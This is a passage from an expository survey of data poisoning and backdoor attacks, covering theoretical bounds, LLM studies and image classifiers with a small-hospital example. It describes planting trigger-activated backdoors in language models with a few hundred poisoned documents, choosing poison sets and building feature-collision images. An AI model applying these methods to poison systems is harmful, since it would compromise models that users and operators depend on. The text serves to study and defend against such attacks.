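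The other extreme is a task with no pattern, where the learner must memorise the label of each of m unrelated inputs. The learner then needs on the order of m clean examples, and an attacker needs to alter only on the order of N/m examples.

### Telling two distributions apart

A more general argument uses two possible worlds in which the same patient has different correct diagnoses. Let U and V be the distributions of labelled scans in the two worlds. The total variation distance δ between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. To diagnose the patient correctly in both worlds, a learner must determine from its training data which world it is in.

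Suppose the worlds differ only in scans with a faint streak, which make up 1% of all scans. In one world these scans show condition A, and in the other condition B, so δ is 0.01. A learner can tell the worlds apart only if its examples include a streaked scan, and 100 random scans include at least one 63% of the time. Wang and colleagues proved that a learner always needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples, because each additional example can improve its ability to tell the worlds apart by at most δ.

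The same number determines how many examples an attacker has to alter. A dataset of 10,000 scans contains about 100 with the streak, and relabelling those makes it look exactly like a dataset from the other world. In general, altering about δN examples is enough, because the two distributions are identical on the remaining share 1 − δ. If n is about 1/δ, the attacker has to alter about N/n examples.

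The shadow example works in much the same way, with δ = ε. The attacker in that example only added examples, so the dataset grew from N to (1 + ε)N and the poisoned share was ε/(1 + ε).

### What the ratio means for small datasets

Ignoring constant factors, a learner with 500 examples can tolerate as many poisoned examples as one with 50,000 if its task needs a hundredth as many clean examples.

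| Training examples, N | Clean examples needed, n | Poisoned examples tolerated, about N/n |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 10 |
| 500 | 50 | 10 |
| 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 5 | 5 |

Cutting the labels from 500 to 100 reduces the tolerance from ten poisoned examples to two if the learning method stays the same. A method that needs ten clean examples instead of 50 brings the tolerance back to ten. Having fewer labels is therefore dangerous when N shrinks faster than n, and a small dataset for an easy task can be safer than a large one for a hard task.

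In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of data efficiency by training on altered copies of images as well as the originals. On one set of photographs, this halved the data needed for a given accuracy. It also roughly doubled the number of poisoned examples the system could provably withstand when combined with partition voting, a defence whose tolerance comes close to N/n.

The last row of the table shows the hospital with a perfect encoder. Because the hospital has five conditions to distinguish, n cannot fall much below five. Its tolerance is therefore about five scans, which is also the number of scans it has for each condition. Constant factors matter a great deal at this size. If the classifier gives each cluster its majority label, relabelling three of the five scans in one cluster is enough to change the diagnosis.

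This calculation assumes that nobody has tampered with the encoder. If an attacker altered the pretraining so that any scan with a corner marker receives the features of condition A, the classifier can fail even though all 25 labelled scans are clean. N includes only those 25 scans, so the ratio doesn't account for poison in the encoder's training data. The encoder lowers n, and so raises the tolerance, only if the hospital can trust it.

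Blanc proves that when an attacker overwrites a share η of the labelled set, a randomised learner can reduce its guaranteed error from 1.5η to η if it also has enough unlabelled examples. The proof again requires that the attacker has not touched those unlabelled examples.

The conjecture concerns the best possible defence, so an ordinary model may not withstand as much poison as a high N/n suggests. The conjecture is therefore compatible with experiments in which a nearly constant number of poisoned examples worked at very different dataset sizes. In 2021, Gao and colleagues found that more accurate methods, such as convolutional neural networks, could be more vulnerable to attacks on single inputs than less accurate ones, and that two common forms of regularisation did not help.

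### Weak points in the argument

In the third case that Wang and colleagues analysed, the examples of k classes form round, overlapping clouds. Here Δ measures how clearly an input belongs to its own class rather than the next nearest one. They proved that a learner needs at least on the order of k/Δ clean examples, and that an attacker can succeed by altering on the order of ΔN/k examples. With five classes, an input that is one standard deviation closer to its own class centre than to the next nearest has a Δ of about 0.38, so ΔN/k is about 8% of N. If the difference is a tenth of a standard deviation, ΔN/k falls to about 0.8% of N.

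This proof gives a minimum for n but does not show that so few examples are enough. The argument from two distributions has the same gap, and a simple calculation suggests that the gap matters when labels are noisy. For example, if a task has only one kind of scan, which is condition A in 55% of cases and B in the other 45%, a learner that chooses the more common label needs about 160 clean examples to choose A with 90% probability. In a dataset of 16,000, N/n is 100. But A leads B by about 8,800 to 7,200, so the attacker must relabel about 800 examples to produce a tie, which is eight times N/n.

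With a split of 51% to 49%, the learner needs about 4,100 clean examples. In a dataset of 410,000 the ratio is again 100, but a tie now requires about 4,100 changes. The discrepancy keeps growing as the split approaches even, so no constant factor can account for it. The conjecture therefore seems too pessimistic for tasks like this, where the answer depends on many weak pieces of evidence. It fits better when a single relevant example determines the answer, as in matching clusters to labels and memorising unrelated inputs.

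The conjecture also applies to one test input at a time. Wang and colleagues argue that this is an advantage because some inputs need more training data than others. In a set of handwritten digits, a 1 is usually easier to learn than an 8, so the two should have different tolerances. For the hospital, this means a single figure for the whole classifier could hide a low tolerance on its hardest scans. It also means that changing any one patient's diagnosis may take far less poison than changing everyone's.

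Finally, the attacker in the conjecture knows the distribution of clean data and can remove examples as well as insert them. Someone who uploads scans to a public collection usually cannot delete anyone else's. Being unable to delete scans makes little difference in the cluster example, because adding N/k wrongly labelled scans to each of two clusters leaves the labels tied in both. Knowledge of the clean data matters more, because an attacker who doesn't know which scans show the faint streak cannot concentrate the poison on them and may need many more than N/n examples to succeed.

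## Whether adding clean data weakens the poison

Adding clean data should weaken the poison. In the class-average classifier, one altered scan has less effect in a larger class, and Kearns and Li's limit depends on the fraction of the data that is poisoned. If neural networks behave the same way, an attacker needs ten times as many poisoned examples for the same effect when the dataset is ten times as large.

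Researchers working on large language models long assumed that adding clean data weakens the poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that the attacker in earlier experiments controlled a fixed percentage of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length they used, but their own attack worked with 250.

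### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model read about 20 tokens per weight, so the larger models saw far more clean text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice as many tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in total.

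Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and turned into gibberish after a trigger phrase, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the phrase too. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted the attack as successful if perplexity increased by more than 50 after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet they worked about equally well on both. The experiment included no counts between 100 and 250, so the threshold is only roughly known.

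Clean data could still be diluting the poison. The larger models had more clean data, but they may also need fewer examples to learn, and the two effects could cancel out. The runs that varied the amount of data at a fixed model size cover only a fourfold range. A separate experiment with Pythia, an existing model with 6.9 billion weights, helps to rule this out. Souly and colleagues resumed its training with poison that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. At every rate, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far.

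Their fine-tuning runs tested a much wider range. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger, and increased the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. The researchers fitted a formula to the results:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−k), with k = 0.86^β

Here n is the dataset size and β is the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in one of 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same results.

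In these runs, only the number of harmless requests grew independently of the poison. The rest of the clean data consisted of harmful requests without the trigger, each followed by a refusal, and the dataset contained exactly one of these for every poisoned example. The experiment therefore did not test the effect of adding 100,000 clean refusals.

A test on GPT-3.5 Turbo partly addresses that objection. The planted behaviour was answering in German, and the clean examples were English answers to questions from the same collection, with no one-to-one matching. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step shifts the weights, mattered more than the size of the dataset. With 1,000 examples in total, lowering the rate to a sixteenth of its value raised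 the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

### Why a larger dataset may not lower the dose

Part of the explanation may be that neural networks usually train on small batches of examples and adjust their weights after each batch. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 examples contains 50 poisoned ones, and training goes through it once in batches of 32. Most of the poisoned examples land in separate batches, and each makes up 1/32 of its batch.

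Adding 90,000 clean examples changes neither of those numbers. It adds about 2,800 batches, nearly all free of poison. These batches weaken the backdoor only if they undo some of the weight changes the poison caused, and clean examples without the trigger may undo little.

The outcome could be different with full-batch training, where each adjustment uses the whole dataset. Adding the clean data would then reduce the poison's share of every adjustment from 0.5% to 0.05%, so over the same number of adjustments, the poison would have a tenth of its former weight.

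In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) took poisoned sets that worked under full-batch training and doubled the clean data around them. The attack success rate then fell to 0% under full-batch training, but reached 71% in some small-batch runs on the same data. Results varied between runs, and the researchers did not test why the two methods differed.

Souly and colleagues found that packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each one less effective. They suspect this is because a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn a backdoor.

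### Poison that needs clean data to work

Clean data can even make an attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up a trait from the outputs of another copy of itself even when the trait is not visible in them.

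The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on those lists. It never answered in German. When they fine-tuned it on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 that the ordinary model had written for other users, it answered 72.0% of chat prompts from Michael in German and still answered everyone else in English.

They also kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate of German answers was 0% when none or all of the lists were poisoned, and peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned. In a repeat with newly generated lists, the rate peaked when 35% were poisoned, and was only 36.7% when 30% were. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, although its general shape was similar in both runs.

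Adding clean data also lengthens training, which could have caused the increase. To check, the researchers trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture needed, and the rate stayed at 0%. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones gave a rate of at most 4.0%. When they removed the users' names from all the examples in nine versions of the experiment, the German answers disappeared in every one. The German answers also disappeared when they replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers, so the clean data had to resemble the poison to increase the rate.

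The effect also occurs with traits that aren't copied from another model. In another test, each of 600 poisoned examples showed the user Michael asking for a bird and receiving a name that had gone out of use since the 19th century. Trained on these alone, Qwen3-8B answered unrelated questions like a person of that century 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 examples of names still in use raised the rate for Michael to 71.9%. Another language model graded the answers, and the researchers found it lenient.

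In an experiment with a small classifier of handwritten digits, Clarke and colleagues added a white corner patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. The training data also included 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The trained network classified 9.8% of new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 when they had the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%.

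The backdoor became stronger as clean images were added, even though the network trained on each poisoned image fewer times. That number fell from about 38 to eight because every digit run had the same number of training steps.

When trained on the poison alone, the network also classified 83.5% of unpatched images of 0 to 4 as 7, a fault that any accuracy test would reveal. Adding the clean images removed that fault but left a hidden backdoor, which now also worked on digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

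### Telling the task and the trigger apart

Either the shape of the digit (0 to 4) or the patch could explain why a poisoned image is labelled 7. The two always occur together in the poisoned images, so those images cannot be used to tell which one should mean 7, a problem statisticians call confounding. A network tends to rely on whichever feature needs the smaller change to its weights, which here is the shape. Clean images of the same digits rule out the shape, which leaves the patch.

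In the German experiment, the two features are the number-list task and the name Michael. A model that links German to number lists won't answer an ordinary chat question in German, because the question doesn't involve a number list.

Clarke and colleagues describe this with a regression that has one coefficient for the task, s, and one for the trigger, t. If the full planted trait has size 1, training minimises

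n_p(1 − s − t)² + q n_c s² + a s² + c t²

The first term covers the n_p poisoned examples, which contain both features and should produce the whole trait. The second covers the n_c clean examples, which contain only the task and should produce none of the trait. q is the similarity between the clean task and the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The last two terms are penalties for changing the original model. The penalty on the task, a, is much smaller than the penalty on the trigger, c, because a network represents the whole task far more strongly than a single name.

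Setting the derivatives to zero gives

n_p(1 − s − t) = (a + q n_c)s = c t

Solving for t gives the share of the trait, L, that the model shows on a prompt with the trigger but not the task:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500, values they chose rather than measured. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, c/n_p is 0.3 and c/a is 30, so L is 1/31.3, or about 0.03, and the task coefficient absorbs 96% of the trait. With 100,000 clean examples of the same task (q = 1), the last term in the denominator falls from 30 to 0.015 and L rises to 0.76. The table gives L for other combinations, with the same constants.

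| Poisoned examples | No clean examples | 1,000 clean | 5,000 clean | 100,000 clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 5,000 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 50,000 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

Increasing the poison a hundredfold makes almost no difference when there is no clean data. When there is plenty of clean data, L can never exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), so its upper limit depends on the poison count, n_p. Adding unrelated clean data does not change L, because q is 0.

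Measurements of the models' internal activity support this account. The researchers compared a model trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists with one trained on 5,000 of those lists plus 100,000 clean ones. They measured how far each model's activity had shifted towards German, on a scale where an explicit instruction to answer in German produces a shift of 736. In the model trained only on poisoned lists, the shift was 100 for Michael and 51 for other users, too little to affect its answers. In the model trained on both kinds of list, there was a shift of 600 for Michael and hardly any for other users.

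The formula fails in some cases. Another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, began to learn the backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones, and learned it fully from 200,000, although the formula implies that poison alone never works. For q = 1, the formula puts the peak at a poisoned share of one half, but in the experiments it was at about a third. The formula also doesn't account for batches or the training algorithm, and Gemma never answered in German when the researchers trained it with a simpler algorithm.

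Clarke and colleagues tested one digit classifier and two language models, with 4 and 8 billion weights. They nearly always fine-tuned the language models by training a small set of added weights, and they did not test pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models.

### When clean data does help

Clean data reliably weakens poison that has no trigger. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, which led it to give harmful answers to 19% to 25% of general questions. Mixing in 30,000 ordinary instructions reduced this to 3.4% to 6.4%, close to the original model's 4.8%.

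A related run used 6,000 examples of the advice, each with a meaningless tag attached as a trigger. With the same 30,000 clean examples, the model gave harmful answers at most 3.6% of the time when the tag was absent, but still 39% to 44% of the time when it was present. The clean examples taught the model to behave well on prompts like their own, none of which contained the tag.

Adding clean data can also weaken the poison when there are too few poisoned examples. With 500 poisoned number lists and 25,000 clean ones, two runs reached German rates of 10% and 24%. With 200,000 clean lists, they reached 0% and 2%. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the highest rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62%, even when there were 400,000 clean ones.

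In these tests the backdoor tended to fail when a batch contained less than one poisoned list on average. This can't be a general rule, because Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on batches of a single example, and fewer than 100 poisoned examples in 100,000 were enough. The results probably differ because their poison contained actual German answers, while the number lists carried only faint traces of the trait.

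Clarke and colleagues list earlier cases in which dilution helped. Poisoning less than about 5% of the human preference data used to train a chatbot failed to create a general backdoor, and drawing a quarter of a student model's training set from an unaffected teacher almost stopped a trait from passing to the student.

The order of the training data also matters. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and then continued on clean data, attack success fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples. Clean examples that contradict the backdoor work faster. A further 100 German questions with English answers cut the success of the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%.

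More complicated behaviour may need more poison. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted documents in a pretraining corpus of 100 billion tokens to make a model that operates a computer run an attacker's command. After several stages of clean training, they gave the model 32 attempts at each test prompt. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a model with 4 billion weights issued the command at least once on 20.0% of the prompts. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it did so on 1.4%.

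The corpus stayed the same size in these runs, so the number of poisoned documents and the poisoning rate fell together, and their effects can't be separated. Each lower rate also had only one run. Even so, 2,500 poisoned documents barely produced this backdoor in models that were later trained on clean data, while 250 were enough to produce gibberish in models that were not. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple behaviour, measured at the end of pretraining.

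### Which examples and which model

Results from different studies are hard to compare because small choices in an experiment can change them greatly. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found that attacks were highly sensitive to the test setup and might not carry over to realistic conditions, so they built a common benchmark.

Muhamed and colleagues have since shown that attack success also depends on which examples are poisoned. Across three backdoors in Llama-3-8B, it ranged from 3% to 80% even though they kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed. For one backdoor, which made the model refuse any request that mentioned a certain date, they added nine poisoned examples to 900 clean ones. Randomly chosen sets of nine worked on 20% of test requests on average, while a set chosen with the help of a program that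 predicts how well a whole set will work reached 80%.

In a smaller version with four poisoned examples, the four that were best individually reached 49%, and four copies of the single best one reached 0%. A set built one example at a time, keeping the best addition at each step, reached 76%. Adding up each example's estimated influence misses these interactions, which is why the researchers looked at whole sets. In the tests on Llama-3-8B, sets chosen with the program's help beat the best influence-based selections by 30 percentage points on average.

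This attack requires repeated training. The program learned from about 1,500 practice runs, each of which fine-tuned a model and measured the result, and these runs require data similar to the victim's. Sets chosen for Llama-3-8B transferred only partly to nine other models. For two of the three backdoors, they beat the best of ten random sets on six of the nine models, and for the third, on four. Tests with random poison can therefore greatly understate the worst case, although an attacker who knows little about the victim may not come close to it.

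Model size also matters, and larger models are usually more vulnerable. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, planted 100 poisoned examples in the training data of language models of several sizes. The attack caused more than twice as many errors in a model with 3 billion weights as in one with 770 million. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, found that larger models were more vulnerable in most of the model families they tested, but less vulnerable in the Gemma-2 family. They found no strong evidence that size matters less at lower poisoning rates.

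In 2026, Hu and colleagues saw the same trend when they trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens. With a trigger that appears in ordinary file names, attack success was 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% for 1.7 billion and 92.7% for 4 billion. If larger models learn backdoors this much more easily, that could offset some of the dilution in the pretraining runs by Souly and colleagues, where larger models were trained on more data.

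### What changes in a small dataset

An attacker may need very few poisoned examples when the training set is small and the model is already capable. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-weight model, on 200 clean examples and two poisoned ones meant to make it refuse requests containing a trigger. Random pairs of poisoned examples worked on 16% of test requests on average, and a selected pair worked on 72%. But a person could read all 202 examples in an afternoon, and the two poisoned ones would stand out because they show harmless questions followed by refusals.

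A small set can also lack the clean examples that a backdoor needs for contrast. Suppose an attacker adds the corner marker to all five of the hospital's condition B scans and labels them A. The network can then learn that the appearance of condition B means A, without using the marker. It will misdiagnose ordinary patients with condition B, which a test that includes them will show. If the hospital later adds several hundred correctly labelled B scans from a neighbour, the network's accuracy will recover, but the marker may now work as a trigger. Testing the original 25 scans on their own would not have revealed the trigger, so the hospital should test outside data mixed with the data it will train on.

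But the hospital can't rely on a lack of contrast for protection. If an attacker alters only one B scan, the four clean ones still provide contrast. A pretrained model may also provide some. In the regression, the penalties for changing the original model act like extra examples without the planted trait.

If the hospital instead collects 50,000 scans from outside, 250 poisoned ones would make up 0.5% of them. A radiologist who checks 100 scans at random has a 39% chance of seeing at least one poisoned scan. In a pool of 500,000, the chance falls to 5%. The experiments on language models give little reason to think that the same 250 scans would do less harm in the larger pool.

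## Pretrained features and few-shot classifiers

Transfer learning means training a network on one task and reusing most of it for another. The hospital does this when it puts a small classifier on top of a borrowed encoder. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual steps. The developer copies every layer of the pretrained network except the last and adds a new last layer with one output for each new class. They then freeze some or all of the copied layers, so that training does not change their weights, and train the rest on the new labelled examples. In 2019, tutorials from Google and Facebook recommended training only the new last layer.

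With all the copied layers frozen, the new layer receives only a scan's features, not its pixels. It multiplies the features by its weights to get a score for each condition, and the highest score gives the diagnosis. Two scans with the same features therefore get the same diagnosis, even if they would look nothing alike to a radiologist.

### Images that collide in feature space

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, built a targeted attack on this weakness, which they call feature collision. The attacker chooses a target t, such as a photograph of a fish that the model should mistake for a dog, and a base image b, such as an ordinary photograph of a dog. The attacker then looks for a poisoned image p that looks like the dog but has the features of the fish:

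p = the image x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of features that the encoder produces for x. The first term is the squared distance between the features of x and those of the fish. The second is the squared distance between the pixels of x and those of the dog, and β sets how closely the result must resemble the dog.

A reviewer who looks at the image p sees a dog and correctly labels it "dog", but the classifier receives the features of a fish paired with that label. To fit this example, the classifier has to move its boundary so that this point in feature space, which is right beside the real fish, counts as "dog".

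If w is a linear classifier's weights for "dog" minus its weights for "fish", its scores for p and t differ by at most ‖w‖ × ‖f(p) − f(t)‖. When w has length 2 and the features are 0.1 apart, the scores differ by at most 0.2, so a classifier that gives the poison a score of 5 in favour of "dog" must give the fish at least 4.8.

Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on Koh and Liang's task, with a frozen Inception v3 encoder and 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. For each of 1,099 test photographs, they added one poisoned photograph to the training set and retrained the last layer. All 1,099 attempts succeeded, compared with 57% when Koh and Liang altered a single training photograph. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%, and accuracy on the whole test set fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average.

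The attack's 100% success rate is partly due to the number of weights. The last layer had 2,048 features and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every label, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues say that attackers should not expect 100% success in general. The hospital, however, has 500 features and only 25 scans, so every leverage equals 1.

The attacker in this experiment knew the encoder but not the other training photographs. Shafahi and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because many developers build on the same few public networks.

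### When training changes the encoder too

Feature collision works less well if the developer retrains every layer. Shafahi and colleagues tested this with a small pretrained network that sorted tiny photographs into ten classes. A single poisoned photograph of a frog, with the features of an airplane, had no effect. Retraining changed the early layers so that the poisoned photograph's features moved back among those of other frogs, while the airplane's features stayed where they were.

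The attack began to work with about 50 poisoned images, each made from a different base image and blended with a faint copy of the target. With 50 such images, the attack got a chosen bird classified as a dog in about 60% of attempts. It got airplanes classified as frogs in 53% of attempts when the airplanes were chosen at random, and in 70% when they were the ones the model had been least sure about.

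These runs still began from pretrained weights. In 2020, Schwarzschild and colleagues included networks trained from random weights in their benchmark and also tested frozen encoders pretrained on separate photographs. They limited every pixel change to about 3% of the brightness range. The table shows the share of 100 attempts that succeeded for each of four attacks on the ten-class photographs.

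| Attack | Frozen encoder, known to the attacker | Frozen encoder, unknown | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26% |

The frozen encoders came with 2,500 training images, 25 of them poisoned. Training from scratch used the full dataset with 500 poisoned images.

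Feature collision did much worse here than in its original tests, partly because those tests favoured the attacker. Some of the original poisoned images were visibly altered, including a cat distorted beyond recognition. When Schwarzschild and colleagues reconstructed one of the original setups, the attack succeeded 92% of the time. Adding random flips and crops to the training images, which is standard practice, lowered the success rate to 51%. Mirroring the target photograph lowered it to 7%, so an attacker who cannot predict the exact image may fail.

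Convex Polytope was meant to work without knowledge of the victim's encoder. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, notes that earlier clean-label attacks had relied on complete knowledge of the victim's model. The method surrounds the target with several poisoned images, so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs. A linear classifier's score for the target is then the same weighted average of its scores for the poisoned images, so if it labels them all "dog", it must label the target "dog" too. This holds only if the target also lies among the poisoned images in the victim's feature space. In the benchmark, the method did no better than feature collision on unknown encoders.

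Attacks on networks trained from scratch have improved, and *MetaPoison* (2020) claims the first clean-label success against such networks. But a hospital with 25 scans could not train a useful network from scratch. The columns for frozen encoders are more relevant to small datasets, and in those columns the strongest attack's success depended mostly on the attacker's knowledge of the encoder.

### Three families of few-shot classifier

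Even 2,500 images is a hundred times as many as the hospital has. Methods designed for such small support sets first learn from a large labelled dataset of other classes, called an auxiliary dataset. Liu and colleagues sort these methods into three families.

Fine-tuning methods use ordinary transfer learning. The developer pretrains an encoder on the auxiliary data and trains a new last layer on the support set. Liu and colleagues use a version called Baseline++.

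Prototypical networks average the encoder's features for each class in the support set and assign a new image to the class with the nearest average. This requires no training on the support set. The developer trains the encoder beforehand on the practice tasks of meta-learning, so that the nearest average tends to belong to the correct class.

MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, searches for good starting weights. On each practice task it takes a training step on the small support set,

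θ′ = θ − α∇L_support(θ)

and then measures the loss of θ′ on other images from the same task, called the query set. It adjusts θ so that this second loss becomes small on average over all the practice tasks. The hospital would start from the resulting θ and take a few steps on its 25 scans.

A poisoned image affects these families differently. Suppose an attacker adds one scan with exactly the target's features to the five scans of condition A. A classifier that fits every label will call the target A. In a prototypical network, the added scan moves A's average only a sixth of the way towards the target. The target changes class only if it was less than 1.2 times as far from A's old average as from its own class's average. With one clean scan per condition instead of five, A's average moves halfway to the target, and the limit rises from 1.2 times to twice as far.

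### Altering the support set to ruin accuracy

An attacker can do more damage by designing several poisoned images together. Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner tested this in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* (2022) on Simple CNAPS, a relative of prototypical networks whose encoder also adapts to each task. They traced each pixel's effect through the whole adaptation to the support set and changed the pixels in the direction that made the adapted classifier worse. They aimed to lower overall accuracy, without a trigger or a particular target.

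They altered a fifth of the images in every class, changing each pixel by at most 5% of the brightness range. Accuracy on new photographs fell from 71.4% to 8.9% for bird species, and from 64.6% to 13.5% for everyday objects in up to ten classes. Accuracy on the everyday-object photographs they had used to design the poison was 1.6%, far below the 10% or more expected from guessing. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell less, from 90.3% to 68.9%.

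The support sets in these tasks contained up to 500 images, so a fifth could be as many as 100. The attacker also knew the model completely. Oldewage and colleagues then tried the same poisoned images on other models. For this test they used tasks from a collection with 100 classes and allowed larger pixel changes, up to 30% of the range. They describe changes of this size as mostly imperceptible, which seems optimistic. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack.

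| Share of support set altered | Model the attacker knew | Same encoder without adaptation | Different encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54.2% → 3.2% | 50.2% → 4.6% | 39.1% → 10.2% |
| Half | 54.5% → 3.6% | 50.5% → 32.7% | 40.1% → 28.9% |

When half the images were clean, most of the damage disappeared on the other encoder, even though it shared the known model's general design and training data. An attack that needs less computation did about as well on that encoder, reducing accuracy to 29.9%. It alters each image separately to fool a classifier that has already adapted to the task, then puts the altered images into the support set. Designing the images together helped a great deal against the known model but hardly at all against the other encoder.

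Three attempts to make the attack transfer better failed, but a fourth had some success. The researchers labelled the attacker's copy of the support set with the victim model's predictions, so that the two models drew more similar boundaries. Accuracy on the other encoder then fell from 43.9% to 19.2%. An attacker who can send images to the victim's classifier and see its predictions therefore has an advantage.

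The hospital would notice an attack like this if it tested the classifier on enough clean scans. But it has only 25 scans in total, so it may have few left for testing, and it could easily blame poor accuracy on the lack of data.

### Why ordinary backdoors fit badly into 25 images

A backdoor must not reduce accuracy on clean inputs, which is harder to achieve when the support set is small. In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested six well-known backdoor attacks on 5-way 5-shot tasks. Four use wrong labels and differ in their triggers: BadNet adds a small patch, Blended mixes in a faint pattern, Refool imitates a reflection, and WaNet warps the image. Label-Consistent and TUAP keep the correct labels but leave a visible pattern on the poisoned images.

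The first three numeric columns of the table give attack success rates and the last three give clean accuracy, all in per cent. The last row is Liu and colleagues' own attack. The two attacks with correct labels need a trained classifier to design their poison, so they do not apply directly to prototypical networks.

| Attack | Success, Baseline++ | Success, MAML | Success, prototypical network | Accuracy, Baseline++ | Accuracy, MAML | Accuracy, prototypical network |
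|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2 | 18.1 | 17.3 | 71.4 | 65.2 | 69.9 |
| BadNet | 36.2 | 50.4 | 20.6 | 64.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 |
| Blended | 52.3 | 65.6 | 21.1 | 62.9 | 54.3 | 50.5 |
| Refool | 69.8 | 50.4 | 17.1 | 65.3 | 54.1 | 51.1 |
| WaNet | 59.7 | 44.0 | 20.7 | 46.2 | 54.0 | 26.3 |
| Label-Consistent | 14.5 | 26.4 | – | 55.1 | 62.3 | – |
| TUAP | 34.8 | 77.1 | – | 64.9 | 58.6 | – |
| Liu and colleagues | 89.1 | 81.2 | 60.1 | 65.5 | 63.6 | 61.6 |

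On the prototypical network, the four ordinary attacks had success rates little higher than an unpoisoned model's mistakes would produce, and they lowered accuracy by about 20 points or more. The results on the other two families give less clear support to Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the existing attacks failed. Refool had a 69.8% success rate on Baseline++, with almost the same clean accuracy as their own attack, and TUAP had a 77.1% success rate on MAML.

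Their explanation is that ordinary triggers barely change an image's features. The encoder places a triggered image close to its clean version, and a handful of examples is too few for the classifier to learn the difference. With little poison, the classifier fits the clean features and does not learn the trigger. Adding more poison makes it fit the trigger but lowers its accuracy on clean images.

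A simplified prototypical network makes this trade-off easy to calculate. Suppose the trigger always shifts features by the same vector v, in a direction unrelated to the differences between conditions. The attacker alters condition A's scans so that A's average moves by a fraction s of v. Any scan with the trigger then gains an advantage for A, in squared distance, of

(1 − (1 − s)²)‖v‖²

over the other conditions. A clean scan, meanwhile, ends up s²‖v‖² further from A's average than before.

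Putting the trigger on one of A's five scans gives s = 0.2. The advantage is then 0.36‖v‖² and the penalty for clean scans of A is 0.04‖v‖². Putting it on all five gives s = 1, and the penalty equals the advantage, so the classifier has trouble recognising A without the trigger. The attacker does best with a small s and a large v. Ordinary attacks use triggers with a small v, and no choice of s makes up for that.

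The other obstacle for an attacker is that the victim may see the poison. A person looking at five images labelled "bowl" will notice if one is a wolf, and will probably notice if several have the same odd patch. Refool's 69.8% therefore applies only if the victim doesn't look at the support set.

### Changing every image a little

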